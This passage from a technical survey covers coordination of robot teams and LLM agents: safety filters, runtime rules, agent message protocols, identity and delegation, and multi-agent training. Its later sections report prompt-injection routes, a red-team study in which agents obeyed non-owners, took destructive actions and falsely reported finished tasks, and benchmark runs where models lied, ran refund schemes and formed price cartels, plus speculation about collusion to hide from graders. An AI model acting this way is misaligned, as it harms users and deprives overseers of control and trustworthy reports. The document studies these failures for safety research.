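√(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − D))

where αᵢ and αⱼ are the robots' maximum braking rates, d is the distance between them and D is the distance they must keep. If the robots in the example can each brake at 0.5 m/s², the limit at 3 m is exactly their closing speed of 2 m/s. If they can brake at only 0.25 m/s², the limit is 1.41 m/s, and it is already too late to keep them 1 m apart by braking.

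Every pair of nearby robots adds one such condition. The two robots divide it in proportion to their braking ability, so a robot that can brake three times as hard as its neighbour is responsible for three quarters of it. Each robot can then run its own filter. For 100 robots, a central filter took 238 milliseconds per update, while a robot computing only its own command took about 8 milliseconds. However, robots without central coordination have to react earlier and take longer to get through a crowd. In a physical test, eight small wheeled robots swapped places in a confined space under controllers designed to make them collide. The filter kept them apart, and all eight reached their targets.

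Recent work replaces the hand-written h with a neural network that can handle larger and more varied teams. In *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated teams of eight robots of four types, together with a controller trained to satisfy it. In teams of 128, 98.9% of the robots finished without coming too close to another, so one or two per run still broke the limit, and 95.2% both stayed safe and reached their goals. When the training left out car-like robots, the safety rate averaged about 86% in tests that included them.

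These figures are test results and do not guarantee safety. The accompanying theorem holds only if the learned h is never positive in a collision state and the robots meet the barrier condition at every moment. Training encourages both conditions but does not prove that either holds, and no filter corrects the learned controller's commands while the robots are running.

*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) treats a very large swarm as a density spread over an area and limits that density, so it does not need to count pairs of robots. The method has so far been tested only in simulation.

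### Sensing errors, weak actuators and gridlock

A filter acts on measured distances. If the sensors in the example overstate every distance by 0.5 m, the robots can be 0.5 m apart when the filter computes that they are 1 m apart. A wider margin helps if the designer knows the largest possible error. For random errors, *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* offers a weaker guarantee that the robots avoid collisions with a chosen probability.

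Robots may also be unable to carry out the correction. A robot with neighbours on both sides may have to move left to satisfy one condition and right to satisfy the other. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt have such a robot brake at full force, and designed a more cautious h under which braking is always safe. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) shows that limited braking can cause violations of the barrier condition that tuning cannot remove, and uses a larger safety margin to compensate.

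Safety also depends on how the robots share responsibility for keeping their distance. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated teams of six to twelve vehicles that can accelerate only in the direction they face. They proved that the safety condition for a pair of robots holds under any split, as long as each robot meets its own share. But when mixed fleets split every condition equally, in 51% of control steps at least one robot had no command that met its share, and 118 of 160 runs broke the minimum distance. When a program recalculated the shares at every step, these figures fell to 6.2% and 24 runs. The program needs the state of the whole team, so the robots lose some of the independence of decentralised control. Stronger motors don't always help, because the robots may need to accelerate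 in a direction in which none of them can.

Even a filter that works perfectly can leave robots stuck. In the head-on example, the smallest correction is always to brake, so the robots creep towards each other and stop just over 1 m apart. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, describe other forms of gridlock. A robot may freeze because every move forward seems unsafe, or a group may keep adjusting without making progress (livelock).

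A traffic rule can resolve many of these cases. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt make stuck robots turn in the same direction, so that they circle around each other. This fails if a robot has no safe move, and livelock is still possible. Rostomyan and colleagues use a central controller with preferences for who should yield at a crossing, and give conditions under which deadlock can't occur.

Sinhmar and colleagues' method lets robots settle which goes first without a central controller or messages between them. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed. A robot that would arrive slightly earlier speeds up, and one that would arrive later slows down. This widens the gap between their arrival times, which strengthens each robot's tendency to go first or yield, until the order is clear. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that an order forms in finite time if the robots' sensors reach far enough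 and their motors respond fast enough. Head-on meetings still require a new route.

### Runtime rules for LLM agents

For an LLM agent, the closest equivalent of a safety filter is software that checks each tool call the model proposes, such as a refund or a file deletion, before it runs. The simplest version is a permission check, which might let a support agent read customer records but not delete them. Runtime rules also take the circumstances into account. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm it.

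A robot's filter can replace an unsafe speed with the nearest safe one, but an LLM agent's forbidden refund has no obvious nearest safe version. The software usually blocks the call, and the agent has to find another way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) likewise found a persistent gap between safety and capability when a verifier checked each call. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, short programs that checked tool calls against a database raised task success by stopping unnoticed errors that would have made the task impossible to complete.

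*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with a plan. Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each call against everything the agent has done so far. Under one airline rule, for instance, the agent may cancel a booking only after confirming that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can go back to the plan to see what else it could do.

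They tested this with four models on 207 tasks, which covered airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. The agents broke no rules in any task. With the alternatives, which included AgentSpec and an LLM that judged each call, at most 93% of tasks were free of violations. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without a violation 88% of the time, compared with 56% under the best alternative.

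The perfect score largely follows from the design, since it counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. If a rule is wrong or missing, the monitor won't catch the mistake, and He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results. The monitor was still necessary, because GPT-5.4-mini broke rules in 20% of the airline tasks when it had verified plans but no monitor.

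Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With the full system, it completed fewer overall (18.6%), but all of them within the rules.

### Harm assembled from permitted actions

A rule that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal by itself. Five in a row to the same destination are structuring, a form of fraud in which someone splits a large payment to stay below a regulatory threshold. A rule that checks only the amount of each transfer would approve all five. Marín and Chaudhary propose estimating this kind of hidden risk from an agent's past behaviour, but haven't yet tested how well that works.

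A barrier filter also checks one command at a time, but a series of small, permitted movements can't add up to a crash. The robots' positions and speeds contain everything about the past that matters for a future collision, and h uses them to measure how much room is left. The rule on transfers has no equivalent of h because it ignores the money already sent.

In a group, the actions may also come from different agents. If five agents each send $4,800, no single agent's history shows a pattern. A monitor like the one in Soteria would have to check the group's combined history, but He and colleagues tested theirs only on single agents.

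Nobody can yet write h for a whole inbox or codebase. Doing so would require a description of the current state, a measure of how far that state is from harm, and a prediction of how each action would change that distance. For two robots, all three come from geometry and the laws of motion, but whether an email does harm depends on what it means, who reads it and what they already know. An agent could reveal a planned merger through three messages that each look harmless, and no known formula measures how close the second message comes to revealing it.

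Code has an exact meaning, but a classical result in computer science shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever do a particular harmful thing.

Agents also lack a reliable equivalent of braking. A robot that stops in time usually stays safe, but an agent can't unsend an email, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

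### Where exact rules work

Narrow domains are more manageable because they have written policies and few tools. He et al. needed 24 formal rules for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for the file and document tasks. An LLM drafted the rules and people checked them, which took a few hours per domain. The rules cover only what appears in the record of tool calls. A program can check that a refund amount came from the customer's booking, but not whether the customer told the truth about why they cancelled.

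Some narrow rules work like a barrier function. Suppose a company limits transfers to any one recipient to $10,000 a week. Let h be the amount still available. The software approves a transfer only if h would stay at or above zero. Two transfers of $4,800 leave $400, so the software blocks a third. This guarantees a limit on the weekly total to each recipient, however the agent divides the payments, but it doesn't detect fraudulent intent.

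The limit can also cover a group. Five agents could have $2,000 each, and if every agent stays within its share, the group stays within the limit without the agents exchanging messages. But an agent with a legitimate $4,800 bill couldn't pay it, even if the others had spent nothing. Equal shares caused the same problem for Sah and Keshavan's robots. A shared ledger that reserves the money before each transfer would avoid this problem, provided that the agents can't make payments without using the ledger.

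## How agents exchange messages and prove who they are

A shared ledger can reserve money only if it can identify which agent sent a request and interpret the request. Software agents of the 1990s used formal languages in which each message had a declared purpose. LLM agents use ordinary text, which can express far more but is harder to check.

### Languages with declared meanings

The two best-known formal languages for agent messages are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor FIPA-ACL, named after the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. In both, every message has a declared type, such as "inform" or "request". These types come from the philosophy of language, which treats some statements as actions. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where the referee makes something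 a foul by saying "foul", but a player who says the same word doesn't change the state of the game.

The FIPA (2002) standard defines 22 message types. In one example, agent i asks agent j to deliver a box to a certain location, and j replies with an "agree" message that gives the job low priority. Other types cover the announcement, bid and award in Smith's contract net.

FIPA defined each type in a logic of beliefs and intentions. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if

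Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

In words, i believes φ and doesn't believe that j already has a view, even an uncertain one, on whether φ is true. The intended effect is Bⱼφ, meaning that j comes to believe φ. The intended effect of a request is that j performs the action. Neither effect is guaranteed, because j may distrust the statement or refuse the request.

Critics objected that nobody can check an agent's beliefs from outside. Suppose a robot reports that an aisle is clear when it is blocked. The robot may have lied or misread a sensor, or its program may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief, and the message would be the same in each case. FIPA acknowledged that it had not worked out how to test whether an agent obeys the definitions. The standard also did not cover insincere agents, although agents that negotiate for rival companies have good reasons to be insincere.

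The alternative is to define messages by the public commitments they create. *G2CP* (2026) traces this approach to Singh, who argued for basing meaning on social facts that others can observe. When j sends "agree", it commits to delivering the box. It fulfils the commitment by delivering, and breaks it if a deadline passes before it delivers or i releases it from the commitment. Anyone who can read the messages and see the box can tell which of these happened. Commitments can also be conditional, as when a seller's quote commits the seller to deliver if the buyer pays. The method works less well for a promise such as "I will review the contract carefully", because an observer can't easily tell whether the agent kept it.

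FIPA-ACL never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) attributes this to FIPA-ACL's cumbersome formal vocabularies. A message could include the name of the vocabulary it used, but the standard had no way to reconcile different vocabularies.

### Typed robot messages and marks in the environment

In ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, programs publish messages on named channels called topics, and each topic has a fixed message type. A standard velocity command, for instance, contains three speeds in metres per second and three turning rates in radians per second. The command's meaning doesn't depend on what the sender believes or wants.

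A message can match its type and still be wrong, as when a broken sensor publishes an incorrect distance. Message types also limit what robots can tell one another. A robot can't report that a spill has blocked an aisle unless a developer has defined a message for that. ROS 2 can use certificates to control which programs may join the network, but this protection is off by default.

Agents can also coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings, which biologists call stigmergy. Ants that find food lay a scent trail on the way home. Other ants follow and strengthen the trail, and it evaporates when they stop using it. Robots can do the same with electronic tags or marks on a shared digital map. Coding agents leave to-do lists, comments and half-finished files for one another.

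These marks let agents cooperate without being active at the same time or knowing that the others exist. But a comment in a file doesn't disappear on its own, and a later reader may not know who wrote it or whether it is still true. Shared storage can also give agents a communication channel that their operator didn't intend, as with the unsanctioned message board of July 2026.

### Free text in a group

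*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers chat rooms where LLM agents advise the operators of a nuclear power plant. An agent writes its answer from a snapshot of the conversation, so if an alarm sounds while it is writing, even a well-reasoned answer may be out of date. Several agents may answer one question at once, or two may keep replying to each other needlessly. Participants in one discussion may assume that a pump is available after those in another have established that it isn't.

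Hildebrandt recommends timestamping readings, addressing questions to particular agents, and having agents send an explicit "pass" message when they have nothing to add. Without that message, the group may mistake a crashed agent's silence for agreement. Hildebrandt supports these design proposals mainly with research on human conversation and teamwork.

### One delegated task, step by step

Two protocols now standardise much of the exchange around the text of agents' messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the delegating agent sees only the task's progress, not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

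Suppose a travel-planning agent asks a mapping company's agent for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

1. **Finding the agent.** The planner downloads the mapping agent's card, a file that lists its skills, its web addresses and how to log in. If the card is signed, software can check that nobody has altered it. A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so the planner's model or a separate program has to judge whether the agent suits the job.
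2. **Sending the request.** The planner sends its message with a protocol version and a credential. A2A's Go software library on pkg.go.dev has separate errors for an unsupported version, missing or invalid credentials and a lack of permission. No check establishes whether both agents understand "avoid tolls" in the same way, for example whether it rules out a free road with an optional toll lane.
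3. **Following the work.** The mapping agent opens a task with its own number and reports when the state changes, for example from "submitted" to "working". A2A rejects impossible steps, such as cancelling a finished task. How to do the work is up to the mapping agent.
4. **Calling a tool.** The mapping agent uses MCP to call a route-finding program. Under the Model Context Protocol's specification of July 2026, the request must name the tool in a header, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest of the message. The model chooses the tool and its inputs. If the tool needs a confirmation from the user, the server can ask for it before completing the call.
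5. **Asking for permission.** If the agent needs approval to buy traffic data, it can change the task's state to "authorisation required". The planner can answer, refuse or pass the question up to its own user. The change of state doesn't authorise anything, and the agent must not assume that a credential it receives now also covers later messages.
6. **Returning the result.** The mapping agent attaches the route and marks the task as completed. A2A can confirm that the updates arrived in a valid order, but not that the route avoids tolls.

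The task record resembles a public commitment, since both sides can see that the mapping agent accepted the job. But the mapping agent also decides when to mark the job completed. The planner could get stronger evidence that the job was done by having a separate program check the route against a list of toll roads.

The gap in the second step is common to such protocols, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026). In an example from *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, a request to book a flight is valid, but the protocol doesn't establish what "New York" means, so the receiving model may have to guess which airport the sender wants.

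### Messages that change what the reader does

A false number from one robot can send another to the wrong place, but it doesn't change the second robot's program or goal. An LLM agent reads messages, documents and tool results in the same context as its instructions, so the model has to work out which text to obey and which to treat as information. If it gets this wrong, a sentence in a document may give the agent a new goal. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

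*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes several ways malicious instructions can reach an agent. A malicious MCP server can hide instructions in a tool's description that get the agent to leak data. A web page can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated job weeks later. In a team, one compromised subagent can pass harmful instructions to other agents that trust it.

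The last case undermines the fault limits from the section on hostile members. An honest agent that adopts a hostile agent's instructions becomes hostile itself, so a group that started within the limits can exceed them during the task.

Little research covers slow attacks, which build up across sessions or have no single moment of attack. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and the time an attack takes, which gave 144 entries because some papers fell into several categories. Only nine entries concerned slow attacks on agent groups, their wider ecosystem or their governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain. No benchmark in the survey tested slow attacks on any part of the system.

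Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train models not to follow instructions in it. This lowers the risk, but a model may still follow them. The permission checks in the previous section are more dependable because they apply regardless of what the model has read. However, they don't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take.

### What happened in *Agents of Chaos*

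In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers try to make six LLM agents fail over two weeks in February 2026. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine and an email account, and could run commands and rewrite its own operating instructions. Owners, other people and some of the agents shared chat servers.

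Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and count at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Some used computing resources without limit, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study also found a partial system takeover and vulnerabilities to impersonation.

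In one case, an agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret that a non-owner had entrusted to it. Its owner could no longer use the agent's mailbox, and the agent hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An orchestrator that relies on "completed" messages would accept these false reports.

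The study doesn't show how often agents fail in this way. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and some of their attempts failed. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the results are better evidence about agents that interact with several people than about groups of agents that run by themselves.

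### Identifiers and signatures

Shapira and colleagues distinguish a displayed identity from verified authority. An agent that receives an order needs to know whether the sender has the authority to give it. Identity also matters when agents vote. A group of ten can tolerate three hostile members, but that guarantee fails if one attacker can register four agents under different names.

MCP requests include the client program's name, but the client supplies that name itself, so a server needs a credential to confirm who is calling. A2A agents usually publish their cards at a fixed path on a web domain, which links each agent to whoever controls the domain. According to *The Cost of a Hop* (2026), the Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers to find agents. An owner can create such an identifier without a central registry and link it to a public key.

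The publisher's software puts an A2A card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The reader's software rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if an attacker has changed even one character of the agent's web address.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is more cautious, explaining that a signature protects the card from alteration but doesn't prove who published it. An impostor can sign a fake card with their own key. Anyone relying on the card must find out from a trusted source which key belongs to the mapping company, and then decide whether to trust that company. A valid signature also doesn't make the text safe to read, because the publisher may have put harmful instructions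 in the card before signing it.

Agent identity has no settled standard. Reid and colleagues list it among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology named agent identity and authorisation as priorities for its new work on agent standards. Any legal duty to identify an agent is separate from these standards.

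### Signed delegation

An agent that acts for someone also has to prove what that person has allowed. With signed delegation, a user might sign a statement that an orchestrator may spend $500 on travel before Friday. The orchestrator could then sign a narrower statement letting a subagent spend $300 on a flight. Before accepting the booking, a payment service would check both signatures and the date, and confirm that the second permission falls within the first. If anything goes wrong, the statements show who authorised whom.

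Agents also have to protect their credentials. Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read one sent in an ordinary message. The new MCP specification binds a client's credentials to the server that issued them, so the client can't reuse them with another server.

Now suppose the subagent reads a web page with a planted instruction and books a $280 flight to the wrong city. Both signatures are genuine and the price is within the limit, so the payment passes the payment service's checks. The signatures prove only that the holders of certain keys approved certain text, not that the subagent understood the request, that its reasons were sound or that the user wanted this flight. A payment service could catch this mistake if the user's signed statement also named the destination.

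## Training agents to coordinate

Signatures and protocols can establish who sent a message, but how an agent responds depends largely on its training. Robots can learn teamwork through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and gradually learn to favour those that bring higher rewards. AI companies have started to train LLM agents for group work in a similar way, and the rewards they choose may affect how those agents later treat one another.

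### Two robots that can't talk

Suppose a person is equally likely to be trapped in the left or the right room, and it takes two robots to free them. Each robot has a sensor that points to the correct room 80% of the time, and the sensors err independently. The team earns 10 points if both robots go to the correct room, earns nothing if both go to the wrong one, and loses 10 if they split up.

| Plan | Both in the correct room | Split up | Average reward |
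|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| Each follows its own sensor | 64% | 32% | 3.2 |
| They share readings, and go left if these differ | 80% | 0% | 8 |

If the robots can't communicate, their best plan is to ignore both sensors. Following the sensors frees the person more often, but the robots split up so often that they do worse overall.

The search is a small example of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two robots, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

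- a set of states, such as where the person and the robots are;
- a set of actions for each robot;
- P(s′ | s, a¹, a²), the probability that state s changes to s′ when the robots take actions a¹ and a²;
- R(s, a¹, a²), a single reward that the whole team shares;
- O(o¹, o² | a¹, a², s′), the probability that the robots then observe o¹ and o²;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A solution gives each robot a policy, a rule that picks an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have made. The best solution has the highest expected total reward. A planner may work out all the policies together in advance, but each robot must then act on its own observations.

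The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of sensor readings. In the example, each robot has four policies (left, right, follow the sensor, or do the opposite), so the team has 16 combinations. If the robots took three readings and chose between two actions after each, the team would have about 268 million combinations, and with five readings it would have about 2 × 10³⁷.

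Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. With two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A fast general method for Dec-POMDPs is therefore provably impossible, whereas for the NP-hard problems in earlier sections it is only unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues expected the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

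In the proof, the environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each of two agents. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is already NEXP-complete.

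Planning with a limited view is harder for a team of robots than for a single robot. A single robot can summarise everything it has observed as a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and plan from that, but two robots with different observations have no common belief to plan from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to this, and notes that a channel that makes every observation public would turn the team's problem into a centralised one.

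However, real messages take time and bandwidth. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. Some classes were much easier than others even without communication. For example, an algorithm can find the best policies in polynomial time for certain problems where the robots have to reach a goal.

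### Learning as a team and meeting strangers

Large teams usually have to use approximate solutions, which they can learn in simulation. A common approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a program called a critic has access to the whole simulated building, including the person's location and every robot's observations. It estimates how good each combination of moves was, and the learning software adjusts each robot's policy towards the better moves. Each policy uses only what its own robot can observe. Once training ends, the developers discard the critic and the robots act independently.

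Training can get stuck on a poor plan. If both robots in the search have learned to follow their sensors, they average 3.2 points. If one switched to always going left while the other kept following its sensor, the average would fall to −1. Neither robot can improve the result alone, so the team may never discover the plan worth 5 points.

The shared reward also creates a credit-assignment problem, because the robots can't tell from it whose action earned it. Suppose one robot finds a person while another is stuck in a corner. Both receive the same reward, so the second robot's policy shifts towards driving into corners. With more robots, each one's contribution becomes harder to detect.

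One way to assign credit in a robot team is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one robot had done nothing and the others had acted as before. A robot that sat idle in a corner then gets no credit. But if two robots find the same person at the same moment, and either could have done it alone, neither gets credit, because removing one wouldn't change the result. If a rescue needs both robots, each gets full credit for it. The credits therefore needn't sum to the team's reward.

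Robots that train together often fail with new partners because they have learned conventions that only their teammates share. In the search, "always left" and "always right" are equally good, so one team may learn the first and another team the second. If a robot from one team were paired with a robot from the other, they would split up every time and lose 10 points. Either robot would average −2.5 if half its partners always went left and half always went right. If every robot followed its own sensor instead, any two new partners would average 3.2. Developers can encourage robots to follow their sensors by training each one with many different partners, but the robots may then do worse with familiar teammates.

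Learned controllers can also have trouble with unfamiliar robots. The controller that Kim, Cho and colleagues trained (see the section on safety limits) became less safe with car-like robots, which were not included in its training.

### Training an orchestrator

Developers can use a prompt to tell an LLM orchestrator how to delegate, but they can also train it to delegate. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a team whose orchestrator creates subagents during a task and chooses a role, a model, tools and instructions for each. The orchestrator therefore has to learn when a subagent is worth creating and what to tell it.

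Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to do this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the swarm can grow to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and gives the reward as

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards performance on the task, the second rewards running subagents in parallel, and the third rewards subagents for finishing. If each term ranges from 0 to 1 and the second and third each have a weight of 0.2, an orchestrator that solves the task alone scores 1, and one that solves it with parallel subagents that all finish scores 1.4. One that starts many subagents but achieves nothing still scores 0.2. The parallelism bonus encourages the model to try delegating but also rewards pointless delegation, so Moonshot reduces both weights in stages during training.

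Moonshot also uses a measure called critical steps, the length of the longest chain of steps, to distinguish real parallel progress from busywork. Suppose an orchestrator takes 5 steps and three subagents work in parallel for 10, 12 and 40 steps. The total is 67, but the longest chain is 45 because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest subagent. Dividing the 40-step job would shorten the chain, but giving a fourth subagent busywork would not.

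Kimi K2.5 was the only commercial system in that review whose developer had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, but the public documents don't contain enough detail for others to repeat the training.

### Deference and false credit

Companies can also train the agents that receive the orders. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) describes how different kinds of group training might go wrong. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

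A subagent in cooperative training is rewarded for doing what an orchestrator asks, so it may learn to defer to other agents in general, including those with no authority over it. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes such training is an important reason its agents defer to one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. The explanation is plausible, but Anderson cites no comparison of models with and without subagent training. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, though this is not confirmed.

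The answer would affect how worrying the behaviour is. If the behaviour comes mainly from subagent training, a developer could change that training. Anderson would be more concerned if agents had learned from other tasks that cooperating is a useful general strategy. Another prediction is that cooperative training may reward short messages, because agents work under limits on tokens and turns, and that people could find those messages harder to read and monitor.

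Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would give agents less reason to defer blindly, but it could create other problems. Agents might leave the work to teammates, claim credit for what teammates did, or hide their own work so that nobody else can claim it. For example, research agents that can see one another's code changes might disguise what each change does. Anderson considers these problems likely given the incentives, but does not present them as observed results.

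In a robot team, a simulator can assign credit by rerunning a search without one robot. This is hard to do with LLM agents, because rerunning a week of software development without one agent would take far more compute. A developer might instead have another model read the record and judge what each agent contributed. But the agents write much of that record, so they can learn to write it in a way that earns them more credit. Anderson warns that adding a grader to catch bad behaviour won't remove the incentive for it, and may teach agents to misbehave more subtly or even to collude to hide it from the grader.

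### Competition in Vending-Bench Arena

Competitive training could teach agents to exploit one another and seek power over rivals. Anderson also suggests that agents trained to resist manipulation might hold their goals more firmly and become harder for people to correct. Nobody has yet shown this resistance to correction, but there is some evidence on exploitation.

The evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Both benchmarks are used to test models, not train them, so they show only how a model behaves after training.

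The instructions encourage ruthlessness. According to *Andon Labs*, a third-party profile of the company, the prompt in the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model behaves under pressure than of how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

Sherry reported in *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business* that Claude Opus 4.6 lied, ran a refund scheme and organised a price cartel with its competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

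According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which didn't show the same behaviour in Vending-Bench 2.

After this change, Andon Labs no longer found deception or power-seeking, but it still caught Opus 4.8 fixing prices, though less often than earlier models. Anderson therefore overstates the result in writing that the lying and cartels "disappeared". In one case, the model joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it declined an unethical action, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. Anthropic concluded that removing the training contributed to the measured improvement between the two models, but its account of the Vending-Bench results includes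 no test of models that differ only in that training.

The change also seems to have made Opus 4.8 a worse trader. At the highest reasoning setting, it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. But the reasoning setting probably explains part of the gap, which was smaller at the next setting down, where Opus 4.8 earned $5,787 and Opus 4.7 earned $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning at the highest setting filled the model's context, so it had to compress its memory more often and forgot more.

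Some of the bad behaviour returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

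In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination. Both models often recognised that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently if real customers had to pay the higher prices.

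Good results on a general safety test don't rule out this kind of behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as the company's most aligned so far on its automated behavioural audit. Andon Labs then had Opus 5 compete with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the three began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times (2026). Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. During the test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. More broken agreements don't necessarily mean more harm, because customers pay less when a cartel member breaks a promise to keep prices high.

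## Language models that direct robot teams

The robot methods in earlier sections start from a list of tasks written by an engineer. A person in charge of a rescue is more likely to give an order like this example from *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025): "There was a storm. Establish communications and survey for damage." It leaves out whether to look for injured people and which robot should carry the radio. With older planners, an expert had to write these details as objectives and constraints. A planner built to find vehicles needed changes to its core algorithm before it could look for paths through a cave. A language model can fill in many of the details from general knowledge.

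A language model can also match parts of a job to different kinds of robot. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Microsoft demonstrated a planner called MAESTRO that takes orders in ordinary language. When the operator asked for "a cold bag", MAESTRO had to pick the robot with a thermal sensor, work out its distance from the bag, move it into position and take a reading.

In RoCo (2023), language models negotiated a joint plan for several robots, and a central motion planner then checked it. SMART-LLM (2023) broke an instruction into smaller tasks, formed teams and assigned the work, according to *HEROIC* (2026).

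### A chemical-spill mission, step by step

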